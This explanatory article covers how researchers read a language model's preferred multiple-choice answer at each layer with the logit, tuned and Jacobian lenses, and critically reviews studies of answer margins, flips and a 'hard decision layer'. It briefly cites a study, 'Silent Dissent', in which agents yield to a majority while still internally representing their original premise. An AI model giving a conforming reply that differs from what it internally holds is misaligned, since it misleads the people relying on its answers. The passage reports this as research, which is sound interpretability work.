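# How a language model's preferred answer changes from layer to layer

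## How an answer is read from a layer before the last

A large language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Nearly all such models are transformers, which pass the input through a stack of similar layers and use only the last layer's result to determine the reply. Since 2020, researchers have had a simple way to turn the earlier layers' results into provisional answers. A 32-layer model therefore gives 32 answers to a multiple-choice question, one per layer, and a user sees only the last. One option may lead from an early layer onwards, or the lead may pass between options until shortly before the last layer. Researchers have studied these sequences, mostly in 2025 and 2026, to find out when a preference forms, how often it reverses and how narrow the lead is. Their studies also raise the question of whether these measurements tell us more than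 the final answer and its probability do.

### From text to scores

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the model the method was first tried on, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its 1.6-billion-parameter version turns each input token into a vector of 1,600 numbers and carries these vectors, one for each position in the text, through 48 layers.

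Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. No layer replaces it. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is what that layer computes, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

After any layer, the residual stream is the sum of the original token's vector and everything the layers so far have added. Information that one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do remove information, by reading it and writing out its negative, so a preference for one answer could in principle appear and later vanish.

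A layer has two parts, an attention block and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, a small conventional neural network). The attention block moves information from the residual streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one, which lets the wording of a question affect the position where the answer must appear. The MLP block works on each position separately.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector to a standard scale and multiplies it by an output matrix, $W_U$, which has one row for each of the about fifty thousand tokens in the vocabulary. This gives every token a raw score, called its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between their logits. If one token's logit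 is higher by 1, that token is about 2.7 times as probable as the other, and if it is higher by 2, about 7.4 times.

A base model is trained only on raw text. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning trains the model further on requests paired with suitable replies, after which it tends to answer. For example, Vicuna 13B is an instruction-tuned version of the base model LLaMA 13B.

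To follow an answer through the layers, researchers commonly give a language model a question with options labelled A to D and prompt it to reply with a single letter. The letter is one token, so the model produces the whole answer in one forward pass (one run of the input through all the layers), at the last token of the prompt. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of groups of language-model agents, takes its readings at the same place, where the agent's reply begins. A free-text answer would spread over many tokens and forward passes, so there would be no single vector to read it from.

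In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) applied softmax to the logits of the answer labels alone. This keeps the options comparable at every layer, but the result no longer shows how the labels rank against the rest of the vocabulary. In an early layer, thousands of unrelated tokens may outscore all four labels, so A can lead B even when the model would be very unlikely to produce either one at that layer.

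### The logit lens

The logit lens comes from a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, by a writer known as nostalgebraist. GPT-2 converts its last vector into logits by a fixed operation. The vectors after the 12th or the 33rd layer have the same length, so nothing prevents us from applying the same operation to them:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell).$$

Softmax turns the result into probabilities as usual. The method needs no training and no change to the model.

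What this reading amounts to is easiest to see from the full computation. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the model's real output as a function of the state after layer $\ell$ plus everything that the remaining layers add:

$$\text{output} = W_U\,\text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} F_k(h_{k-1})\Big).$$

The logit lens sets the sum of all the remaining layers' contributions to zero and shows the answer the model would then give.

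Such a reading is not guaranteed to make sense. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors arbitrarily at each layer. The middle vectors would keep all their information, but the output matrix would turn them into gibberish. The post gives two reasons why real transformers do not behave like this. Each layer adds to its input rather than overwriting it, which tends to keep the vectors in the same coordinates from layer to layer. The usual training procedure also penalises large weights, which favours many small adjustments across the layers rather than a few large ones.

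The readings on GPT-2 mostly made sense. The earliest layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. By the middle of the network, the eventual top token was often already among the leading candidates, and the later layers reordered them. In two passages, the top token changed late. One broke off after "model with 175", where the true continuation was "billion". An early guess was "million", but the model later converged on a comma. The other passage set up a verbatim repetition of "plasma", which reached the top only in the very last layers, although the pattern was plainly visible in the input. nostalgebraist chose the name "lens" as a caution, because the vectors may well hold other information that scores over tokens do not show.

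### The tuned lens

In 2021, nostalgebraist found that the method extracted little useful information from the GPT-Neo family. Belrose and colleagues found the same problem with BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half the layers of those two models, the highest-scoring token was often just the input token.

Applying the output matrix to a middle layer can mislead because it assumes that the layer stores an option along the direction it will have at the output. Belrose and colleagues compared how the numbers in the residual stream vary together (their covariance) at different layers. They found that this covariance drifts steadily, so layers further apart are less alike, and that it often changes sharply at the final layer. The output matrix fits the early layers worst because they are furthest from the output. A few dimensions with very large values can also dominate a reading, and they are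 spread unevenly over the layers.

A constant contribution from the later layers causes another kind of misreading. Suppose that a model's last few layers add 1.5 to the logit of B on every question, and that the earlier layers have come to compensate for it. The logit lens at an earlier layer leaves out that 1.5, so B will seem to trail and then catch up on question after question, and a count of changes in the leading answer will include some that the lens produced. Belrose and colleagues found a distortion of this general kind in GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens systematically favours some tokens over others by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. They argue that its output therefore cannot be read as a belief responding to evidence, because nobody could predict in advance which way such a belief would move.

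Their remedy, the tuned lens, corrects the vector before it goes through the logit lens:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_\ell$, which can undo a rotation or a stretch, and its own vector $b_\ell$, which can add what the later layers would add on average. The *Tuned Lens* software documentation gives the same reason for the correction, which is that a layer may rotate, shift or stretch the representation it receives.

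Belrose and colleagues run ordinary text through the model, which stays unchanged, and adjust $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the reading at layer $\ell$ is as close as possible to the model's own final probabilities. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two probability distributions are identical. They started every correction from the plain logit lens and trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, some 65 million tokens in all. The training target is the model's final output, whether or not it is correct. They chose this target because a correction trained on correct answers could learn facts that the model does not have, and the reading would then reflect the lens's knowledge instead of the model's.

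*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports an objection to the same target, taken from the work that introduced a newer instrument, the Jacobian lens. The objection is that the training rewards whatever correlates with the final output, whether or not the model goes on to produce the output by that route. On prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip the step and show the final answer. It has enough capacity to do this because $A_\ell$ is a full matrix, with nearly 17 million adjustable entries for vectors of 4,096 numbers. The two lenses may therefore distort a count of reversals in opposite ways. The logit lens can show early preferences that the model never had, while the tuned lens can show the final answer before it has properly formed and so conceal a reversal.

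The Jacobian lens replaces the trained correction with a measured one. Its matrix $J_\ell$ measures how a small change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ alters the residual stream at the last layer, on average over a general body of text. The reading is $W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$, which reduces to the logit lens if $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, covers the Jacobian lens alongside the two older methods. The Jacobian lens is also an approximation, because the true effect of a change depends on the prompt and the position, and an average over other texts may not suit the prompt being studied.

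Researchers often have a lens for the base model and want to use it on the instruction-tuned version. Belrose and colleagues tried this by applying a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B. On a set of conversations they found no significant difference from a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on general text the transferred lens did worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte. They tested only one pair of models, and they compared distributions over the whole vocabulary, not the choice between four answer letters. *Silent Dissent* did not rely on this kind of transfer and refitted a Jacobian lens on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, since the ready-made one came from the base version.

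### Margin, change and flip

With any of these lenses we can read a logit for each option after each layer. Let $z_\ell(x)$ be the logit of option $x$ after layer $\ell$, and let $c$ be the correct option. The answer margin is the correct option's logit minus that of its strongest rival:

$$m_\ell = z_\ell(c) - \max_{x \neq c} z_\ell(x).$$

The margin is positive when the correct option leads and negative when a wrong option does. A question's path is the sequence of its margins from the first layer to the last, and the final margin is the one at the last layer. The per-layer change is the margin after a layer minus the margin before it, $m_\ell - m_{\ell-1}$. A decision flip is a change in the margin's sign between two layers of the same forward pass, and the distance to a flip is the margin's absolute value, $|m_\ell|$. Rana (2026) used these terms in *The Shape of Wisdom* to describe the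 answer paths of three instruction-tuned models.

An invented model with six layers shows how the quantities fit together.

| After layer | Margin | Per-layer change | Leading option | Distance to a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | | a wrong one | 0.4 |
| 2 | +0.2 | +0.6 | the correct one | 0.2 |
| 3 | −1.1 | −1.3 | a wrong one | 1.1 |
| 4 | −0.3 | +0.8 | a wrong one | 0.3 |
| 5 | +1.5 | +1.8 | the correct one | 1.5 |
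| 6 | +2.4 | +0.9 | the correct one | 2.4 |

The correct option barely takes the lead at layer 2, loses it at layer 3 and regains it at layer 5. That makes three flips, the last at a relative depth of 83%. After layer 3, the correct option is only a third as probable as its strongest rival, but by the end it is eleven times as probable. Final accuracy measures only whether the final answer is right, so it doesn't capture these changes.

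The final margin also shows that the correct answer had a comfortable lead, but not how the margin changed from layer to layer. Another invented model, with margins of +0.5, +0.9, +1.2, +1.6, +2.0 and +2.4, reaches the same final margin without flipping. Its margin moves by a total of 1.9 logits between the first layer and the last, compared with 5.4 in the table, where much of the movement cancels out. Showing that paths are informative requires comparing answers with similar final margins and finding that a difference like this one goes with something else of interest, such as how easily the answer changes when the question is reworded.

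The per-layer change can also help show which part of a layer moved the answer. Each option's logit is the product of its row in the output matrix with the normalised residual stream, so the margin over a fixed rival measures how far the stream points along the difference between the two options' rows. Attention and MLP blocks both add to the stream, and one can measure how far each pushes it in that direction. Their shares need not add up exactly to the per-layer change, because normalisation rescales the whole vector and the strongest rival may change between the layer's input and output.

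Some studies use the correct option as the reference, while Kim and colleagues use the label that ranks first at the final layer, whether or not it is correct. Their margin always ends above zero, which makes it convenient for comparing how right and wrong answers form, but a margin based on the correct option ends below zero whenever the model is wrong. The same forward pass can therefore produce two different paths, so a flip count is hard to interpret without knowing which reference was used.

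### What the margin leaves out

The distance to a flip is calculated from the margin, so it isn't a separate measurement of how fragile an answer is. In *Shape of Wisdom*, the code repository for the first version of Rana's paper, the three quantities are named state, motion and boundary, and the boundary is the absolute value of the state. The margin column of the table above is enough to calculate the others. If a study reports that answers close to a flip tend to flip at the next layer, part of that result is arithmetic, because a smaller lead takes a smaller change to reverse. After layer 2 the correct option leads by 0.2, so any per-layer change below −0.2 produces a flip, whereas after layer 5 it would take a change below −1.5. Measuring how hard it is to push the network itself from one answer to another requires a different quantity, such as a distance in the hidden state (the residual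 stream vector).

With four options, the margin also misses some changes in the leading option. Suppose that A is the correct answer in the table, and that the scores after layer 3 are 2.0 for A, 3.1 for B, 2.5 for C and 1.0 for D. After layer 4 they are 2.4, 2.2, 2.7 and 1.1. The margin rises from −1.1 to −0.3 and keeps its sign, so there is no flip, even though the leading option has changed from B to C. This matters most for questions that the model gets wrong. The leading option may keep changing among B, C and D until the last layer while the margin stays below zero, and a count of flips would then class the path as steady. Comparing right and wrong answers by their flips can therefore make the wrong ones look more settled than they are.

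Prediction depth avoids this problem. Kim and colleagues define it as the layer at which the top prediction differs from the previous layer's and then stays the same to the end. A switch from B to C therefore counts just as much as one from B to A. In the six-layer example, the prediction depth is layer 5, where the last switch occurs. But prediction depth records only the final switch, not how many came before or how narrow the leads were. Because the two measures capture different information, a study of stability would benefit from reporting both.

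Another difficulty is that the lens applies the output matrix directly to the output of layer 3, which no part of the model does. The later layers read the residual stream through their own weights, and they may not use the direction in which the lens finds a lead for B. Barez and colleagues give a similar warning about earlier work that trained classifiers to extract grammatical and other information from a network's layers. They urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information. *Silent Dissent* provides an example with its main claim, that agents which yield to a majority still represent their original premise. The premise can be read from these agents even though it did not determine their reply.

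To find out whether a model uses a preference, researchers have to alter the internal state and see whether the output changes with it. Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens this way. They found the directions in the residual stream that most affect the lens's readings, erased them one at a time, and compared the effects on the lens and on the model's output. At layer 18 of the small model Pythia 410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model. This is good evidence that the tuned lens relies, on the whole, on features that the model also relies on. But the result is an average over ordinary text in a base model, and it does not establish that a lead of 0.2 for one letter after one layer has any effect on the reply.

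In a second version of the paper from October 2026, Rana ran a more direct test on answers to factual questions. When the model answered a question wrongly, Rana moved its internal state towards the region typical of the right answer. Late in the network, this usually produced the right answer. Moves of the same size in layers before the answer becomes readable almost never did. A reading and a successful intervention at the same depth make a much stronger case than the reading alone.

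### Layers and written reasoning

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and researchers also track how the answer changes from sentence to sentence of that reasoning. Each token of the reasoning takes its own forward pass through all the layers, and the model receives the text it has already written as input to the next pass. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning short after each sentence and forced an answer. They found that the model Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries and wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change.

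A path across layers covers one token position in one forward pass, so the model produces no text between the first margin and the last. The preferred answer can flip several times across layers before the first word of reasoning appears. Even when the answer is steady across every layer at one position, the model may still revise it many sentences later. If the model must answer with a letter immediately, any reversal has to happen within the layers.

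## Nine thousand answer paths in three instruction-tuned models

Rana gave the same 3,000 questions to three instruction-tuned models and recorded the answer margin after every layer to see how often a model had settled on its answer before the last few layers. Rana reported the results in the first version of *The Shape of Wisdom*, posted on 31 May 2026. The arXiv link now opens a second version, which replaced the first in October 2026 and is a different study about short factual answers. Both versions are preprints, which are posted without peer review.

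The questions come from MMLU, a widely used benchmark of four-option exam questions on subjects from school mathematics to law. The models are Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. All three date from 2024 and are small by the standards of 2026. Qwen has 28 layers and the other two have 32 each, so there are 92 readings per question across the three models and 276,000 in total.

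The reference answer is always the correct option. Some models have several tokens for one letter, such as with and without a space in front, so Rana grouped all the tokens that decode to the same letter and gave each group one score. The paper describes no trained correction for the earlier layers, so its readings share the weaknesses of the plain logit lens.

### Four types of path

Rana sorts the paths by whether the final answer is correct and by whether the margin is stable in the last stretch of layers, called the tail. This gives four types: stable-correct, stable-wrong, unstable-correct and unstable-wrong. An unstable-correct path ends on the right answer, but its margin changes too much in the tail to count as stable.

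The paper gives no numbers for that test. The settings in the project's code repository are a tail of eight layers and a minimum absolute margin of 0.3. They suggest that a path is stable if its margin keeps the same sign and stays at least 0.3 away from zero through the last eight layers, although the exact condition may also limit late movement. A lead of 0.3 makes the leading option only about 1.35 times as probable as its strongest rival.

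| Model | Stable-correct | Stable-wrong | Unstable-correct | Unstable-wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 392 | 476 | 1,618 | 514 | 67.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 986 | 417 | 862 | 735 | 61.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 333 | 204 | 1,310 | 1,153 | 54.8% |
| All three | 1,711 | 1,097 | 3,790 | 2,402 | 61.1% |

Rana's main finding is that unstable-correct paths are the largest group, at 42% of all paths. On this account, many correct answers are still unsettled late in the network. The finding holds for Qwen and Mistral but not for Llama, where stable-correct paths outnumber unstable-correct ones by 124.

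Paths that are unstable and correct form the largest group because most answers are correct (61%) and most paths are unstable (69%). If correctness and stability were independent, we would expect about 3,785 paths in this group, and Rana counted 3,790.

### Whether instability marks errors

A user would care about stability mainly if it helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. The counts allow a direct check.

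| Model | Correct answers that are unstable | Wrong answers that are unstable | Accuracy on stable paths | Accuracy on unstable paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 52% | 45% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 64% | 70% | 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 80% | 85% | 62% | 53% |
| All three | 69% | 69% | 61% | 61% |

Across all three models combined, stability does not predict correctness, because opposite patterns in the individual models cancel out. In Llama, unstable answers are more often wrong, and Mistral shows a weaker form of the same pattern. In Qwen, the relation is reversed, and a stable answer is more likely to be wrong than right. A rule that flagged unstable answers for checking would therefore help with Llama, but in Qwen it would flag the better answers.

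Rana concludes that the best behaviour is to reach the right answer and then keep it. The counts support the weaker claim that correctness and stability are separate properties, but they give no general reason to trust an answer more because it has settled.

The choice of reference answer may explain part of the contrast between Qwen and Llama. While a model ranks the four letters almost at random, the correct option trails on about three questions in four. A path that ends at the correct answer therefore usually has to cross zero, while a path that ends at a wrong answer can stay below zero throughout. If the crossing happens in the last eight layers, the correct answers fail the stability test and many of the wrong ones pass.

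The crossing happens at different layers in different models. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, tested the same versions of Llama and Mistral on other question sets. In Llama, the ranking of the options mostly settled at layer 18, and accuracy at earlier layers was close to the 25% expected from guessing. Most correct options should therefore already be ahead by layer 25, where Llama's tail begins.

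They did not test Qwen2.5-7B, but results from a related model, also with 28 layers, offer a hint. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) analyses which option each attention head favours in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (heads are the parallel units that make up an attention block). On a correctly answered question, the right option became the heads' most common choice at a relative depth of about 68%, and 22 of the 28 heads in a layer agreed on it at about 82%. Qwen's tail begins at layer 21, a relative depth of 75%, so this kind of agreement would still be growing inside it.

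A temporary preference for one letter would have a similar effect. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found that the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B fairly strongly prefers A at layer 20 of 28, perhaps because A is so common in text. If the 7B model has the same preference and it lasts into slightly later layers, questions whose answer is B, C or D would enter the tail with A ahead. Counting the path types separately for each correct letter would show whether this happens, but Rana reports only the totals.

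Neither explanation accounts for Mistral. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal put its settling point at layer 20 of 32, well before the tail, but 80% of its correct answers are unstable.

### How the thresholds shape the labels

Rana calls the four types conventions rather than natural kinds, and the counts depend heavily on the two settings. A longer tail or a higher minimum can only move paths from stable to unstable. With a tail of one layer and no minimum, every path would be stable and the unstable-correct group would be empty. The published settings give 3,790 unstable-correct paths, and if 1,040 of them (27%) became stable, stable-correct would be the larger group. Rana gives counts for only one pair of settings, so it is unclear how much looser the test would have to be for that to happen.

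The same minimum may also be stricter for one model than for another. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that models often differ in the absolute scale of their logits. If Mistral's letter scores lie closer together than Llama's, more of Mistral's paths will fail a minimum of 0.3 even where its rankings are just as steady. This could account for Mistral's high share of unstable paths among both right and wrong answers. A minimum set as a fraction of each model's typical final margin would make the comparison fairer. The tail also covers more of Qwen's layers (29%) than of the other two models' (25%), a minor difference.

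The unstable-correct label covers paths that have little in common. The correct option may lead by about 2.0 throughout the tail except for one dip to 0.2, lead by a constant 0.25, or trail until the second-last layer and then win by 3.0. Under the reading of the test given above, all three paths would be unstable-correct, but only the last fits Rana's description of a correct endpoint reached through continuing movement.

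The label also overlaps with the final margin, as the path with a constant lead of 0.25 shows. The tail includes the output layer, so any answer with a final margin between −0.3 and +0.3 is unstable by definition. Some of the label's information is therefore already available from the model's output. The first version does not compare stable and unstable paths with the same final margin, so it can't show that the label adds information beyond that margin.

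The margin doesn't show when one wrong option overtakes another, so in some of the 1,097 stable-wrong paths the model may still have been switching between wrong options in the tail. This matters most for Qwen, where almost half of the wrong answers count as stable.

### What moves the margin

The counts show how the margin changes but not why. The outputs of the attention and MLP blocks change it, but so does normalisation, which is easy to overlook.

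*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) sets out the arithmetic of a layer in the Qwen2.5 family, and Llama and Mistral follow the same plan. The attention block adds its output $a_\ell$ to the stream, and then the MLP block adds its output $f_\ell$:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + f_\ell.$$

The model applies RMS normalisation before the output matrix. This divides the vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average of its squared entries) and multiplies each entry by a fixed weight. We write $r_\ell$ for the root mean square of $h_\ell$ and call it the norm, which is proportional to the vector's length.

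Now take the correct option $c$ and one fixed rival $j$. Let $d$ be the difference between their two rows in the output matrix, with the fixed weights multiplied in. This is the answer direction, and the margin over this rival is

$$m_\ell = \frac{d \cdot h_\ell}{r_\ell}.$$

Multiplying by $r_\ell$ and inserting the layer's sum gives

$$m_\ell\, r_\ell = m_{\ell-1}\, r_{\ell-1} + d \cdot a_\ell + d \cdot f_\ell.$$

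Dividing by $r_\ell$ and subtracting the old margin leaves the per-layer change:

$$m_\ell - m_{\ell-1} = \frac{d \cdot a_\ell}{r_\ell} + \frac{d \cdot f_\ell}{r_\ell} + m_{\ell-1}\left(\frac{r_{\ell-1}}{r_\ell} - 1\right).$$

The attention and MLP shares are each block's output along the answer direction, divided by the new norm. The rescaling share is the remaining term, which depends on the old margin and how much the norm has changed.

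Suppose the correct option leads by 2.0 and the stream's norm is 10, so the stream has a component of 20 along the answer direction. The next layer writes other information that raises the norm to 12.5 but leaves this component unchanged. The lead falls by a fifth, to 20/12.5 = 1.6, even though the layer wrote nothing against the answer. To keep the lead at 2.0, the layer would have had to add 5 along the answer direction.

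If attention instead adds 10 along the direction while the MLP removes 2.5, and the norm again rises to 12.5, the shares are +0.8 for attention, −0.2 for the MLP and −0.4 for rescaling. The margin rises by 0.2, to 2.2. Leaving out the rescaling share would give a rise of 0.6.

Norms tend to grow through the layers. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) attributes this to the residual stream being a sum of more and more vectors. The growth need not be even. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of a layer's output relative to the stream drops sharply near the middle of the network and stays low until the last few layers. If the smaller Llama resembles it, the last few layers can rescale the margin more than any others in the second half, and they are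 part of the tail in Rana's test.

When the norm grows, rescaling shrinks the margin towards zero. In the example, a lead of 2.0 becomes a lead of 1.6, and a deficit of 2.0 becomes a deficit of 1.6. Rescaling can't change the margin's sign, so it can't produce a decision flip by itself, but it makes one easier for the next layer. It can also change a path's label, because the same growth in the norm reduces a lead of 0.35 to 0.28, which is below the minimum of 0.3.

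The equation holds for a fixed rival, but Rana measures the margin against whichever wrong option is strongest at each layer. When a new rival overtakes the old one, the measured margin is lower than the equation gives by the new rival's lead over the old one. For example, if the correct option moves from 1.0 behind B to 0.5 ahead of it while C rises to 0.8 above B, the measured margin is −0.3, which shows no flip even though the correct option has overtaken B.

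Researchers often avoid the rescaling term by treating the scale of the normalisation as a constant, as *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes. Dividing everything by the norm at the last layer makes the contributions of all the blocks and the original token vector add up exactly to the final margin. But the running totals then differ from the margins that the logit lens shows at earlier layers, so the shortcut is better for studying the final answer than the path to it. *IG-Lens* (2026) instead follows the change from layer to layer through the normalisation and the softmax, and its shares add up exactly to the change in probability.

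### Attention and MLP shares in the three models

Rana measured the effect of attention and MLP blocks on a smaller set of 600 questions per model, 150 from each path type. For every layer, the stored data contain one number for attention and one for the MLP, each showing how far the block pushes the correct option ahead of its competitor. The data contain no number for rescaling.

Rana fitted a weighted sum of the two numbers to the per-layer change and tested it on questions not used in the fit. The sum accounted for 90% of the variation in that change for Qwen ($R^2$ = 0.90), 76% for Llama ($R^2$ = 0.76) and 91% for Mistral ($R^2$ = 0.91).

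High values are expected here because attention and MLP blocks are the only parts of a layer that write to the residual stream. If the measurements were exact, only rescaling and changes of rival could make their combined shares differ from the change in the margin. The gap in Llama is therefore more informative than the close fit in the other two models. About a quarter of the variation in Llama comes from these omitted effects or from imprecision in the two summary numbers, and Rana does not separate the causes.

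On stable-correct paths, the attention number averages +0.14 and the MLP number −0.22. On stable-wrong paths, they average −0.16 and −0.18. So on average, attention pushes towards the correct option when the model's answer is right and away from it when the answer is wrong, while the MLP pushes away from it by about the same amount in both cases. Rana considers attention the clearest positive source of margin growth on stable-correct paths.

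Adding up these averages doesn't give the margin. On stable-correct paths they sum to −0.08 per layer, which would lower the margin by more than 2 over a whole network if it applied to every layer, yet these paths all end with the correct option ahead. The fit can compensate by weighting the two numbers differently. So the signs and the contrast between right and wrong paths are more reliable than the absolute sizes.

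Wiegreffe and colleagues found a similar split between attention and MLP blocks in another model, Olmo 0724 7B Instruct. They applied the output matrix separately to what each type of block adds, using questions that the model answered correctly. The MLP blocks raised the scores of all four letters by nearly the same amount. The growing gap between the chosen letter and the next-highest one came from attention at layers 26, 27 and 29 of 32, and within each layer only one to four of the 32 heads noticeably affected any letter. Rana's attention result is more credible because a different model, question set and method produced the same pattern.

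Attention blocks copy information from earlier positions in the text, and the MLP blocks at those positions may have done much of the computation that finds the right option. Readings at the last position show only that information arriving, so they don't establish that attention works out the answer.

The smaller set also uses a different scoring rule, which scores a single token per letter instead of grouping all the tokens for that letter. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which evaluates models on multiple-choice questions, reports many cases in which pooling equivalent tokens changed the top answer. If the probabilities are 0.30 for "B", 0.25 for "A", 0.15 for "a" and 0.05 for "b", the most probable token is "B", but the two tokens for A total 0.40, against 0.35 for B. Similarly, a path could be stable-correct under Rana's grouped scores but have a negative margin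 under the single-token scores. Rana acknowledges the mismatch and keeps the two sets of claims separate, but the path types in the smaller set still come from the grouped scores. It is unknown how often the two rules disagree.

Rana also tried to estimate how a wrong path's final margin would change if the path had the late attention or MLP contributions of a successful one. For each wrong path in the smaller set, Rana replaced the recorded attention or MLP numbers at layers 20 to 27 with those of a stable-correct path from the same model and recalculated the margin. Over all 135,000 pairs, replacing the MLP numbers raised the margin by 4.74 on average, against 1.18 for attention, which reverses the earlier ranking of the two components. When Rana paired each wrong path only with the first stable-correct path on the list, the MLP figure rose to 5.75 and the attention figure fell to −0.31.

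This is weak evidence about the models. Rana recalculated the margin from stored numbers without running the network again, so the result leaves out how the later layers' outputs would change in a real forward pass, where their input would be different. The sign of the attention effect also depends on the choice of pairs. Layers 20 to 27, in Rana's numbering from 0, are the last eight in Qwen but are followed by four more in Llama and Mistral. Rana notes that errors in the recalculation grow late in the network, and presents the result as dependent on the procedure.

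### Deleting parts of the question

In one experiment, Rana ran the models again after deleting a marked piece of the question's text, and measured the margin of the correct answer. The effect is the original margin minus the new one, so it is positive if the deleted text had raised the correct answer's margin.

| Label of the deleted text | Deletions | Mean effect | Median effect |
|---|---|---|---|
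| Evidence | 2,156 | +2.92 | +1.93 |
| Distractor | 1,965 | −2.18 | −1.47 |
| Neutral | 79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The median deletion of evidence reduced the correct option's probability relative to its strongest rival by a factor of about seven. The means are further from zero than the medians, so a minority of deletions had much larger effects than the rest. As a control, Rana shuffled the labels among the pieces of text, and the gap between evidence and distractors fell from 5.09 to 0.48.

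What we can conclude from this result depends on how the labels were assigned. If someone had marked the evidence in each question by reading it, the result would show that the models rely on text a reader would consider relevant. But the paper calls the labels operational and does not explain how Rana assigned them. If the labels were based on whether a deletion raised or lowered the margin, evidence would have a positive effect by definition. The neutral group is consistent with this, since it is tiny and has a mean and median of zero. The shuffled control can't rule it out, because shuffling breaks the link between labels and effects however the link arose.

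The deletions show that changing the question's text can move the margin by several logits in either direction. Measuring this requires only the output layer's margin. Rana reports the effects by type of text, not by type of path, so we can't tell from them whether stable and unstable answers react differently.

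## The layer at which the ranking of options settles

Rana's test checks each path separately for movement in the last eight layers. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal looked instead for a single layer at which a model's answers to a set of questions settle. They report that each of the four models they tested has such a layer, and that it stays the same across datasets and after fine-tuning. They call it the hard decision layer and regard it as a property of the architecture. Their numbers support this description well for one model but only partly for the other three.

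### Averaging the rank of the chosen letter

The models are instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and IBM's Granite-3.3-2B. The questions come from four datasets. CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge, QASC requires combining several facts, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and SuperGPQA has graduate-level questions. For each model and dataset, the researchers drew 100 questions at random and cut longer lists of options to four, keeping the correct one. The prompt ends with an opening bracket, so the next token should be the letter of the model's answer.

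They read the scores of the four letters after every layer with the plain logit lens and rank the letters from 1 (highest score) to 4. Then they take the letter that the model chose at the output layer, whether right or wrong, and trace its rank back through the layers. This rank, averaged over the 100 questions and written $\bar r_\ell$, gives one curve for each model and dataset.

At the output layer the average is exactly 1, because the chosen letter always ranks first there. In layers where the order of the letters has nothing to do with the eventual choice, it is about 2.5. So the curve has to fall by about 1.5 somewhere, and the hard decision layer is the one with the steepest fall:

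$$\ell_{\text{HDL}} = \arg\max_{\ell}\,\big(\bar r_{\ell-1} - \bar r_\ell\big).$$

The paper prints the two terms in reverse order, which would pick the layer where the chosen letter loses the most ground. The version above matches the paper's definition in words and the layers it reports.

The researchers also measure accuracy at each layer, which is the share of questions on which the correct letter ranks first.

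### Where the four models settle

| Model | Dataset | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before it | Accuracy at it | Final accuracy | Average rank before it | Average rank at it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (36 layers) | QASC | 25 | 31% | 70% | 72% | 2.31 | 1.04 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 25 | 23% | 58% | 61% | 2.52 | 1.09 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 25 | 26% | 87% | 86% | 2.42 | 1.01 |
| | SuperGPQA | 25 | 24% | 40% | 41% | 2.22 | 1.05 |
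| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | QASC | 18 | 28% | 59% | 74% | 2.35 | 1.42 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 18 | 25% | 45% | 59% | 2.72 | 1.97 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 18 | 24% | 63% | 80% | 2.54 | 1.52 |
| | SuperGPQA | 23 | 29% | 41% | 32% | 2.11 | 1.58 |
| Granite-3.3-2B (40 layers) | QASC | 32 | 27% | 51% | 67% | 2.41 | 1.56 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 32 | 32% | 45% | 47% | 2.54 | 1.90 |
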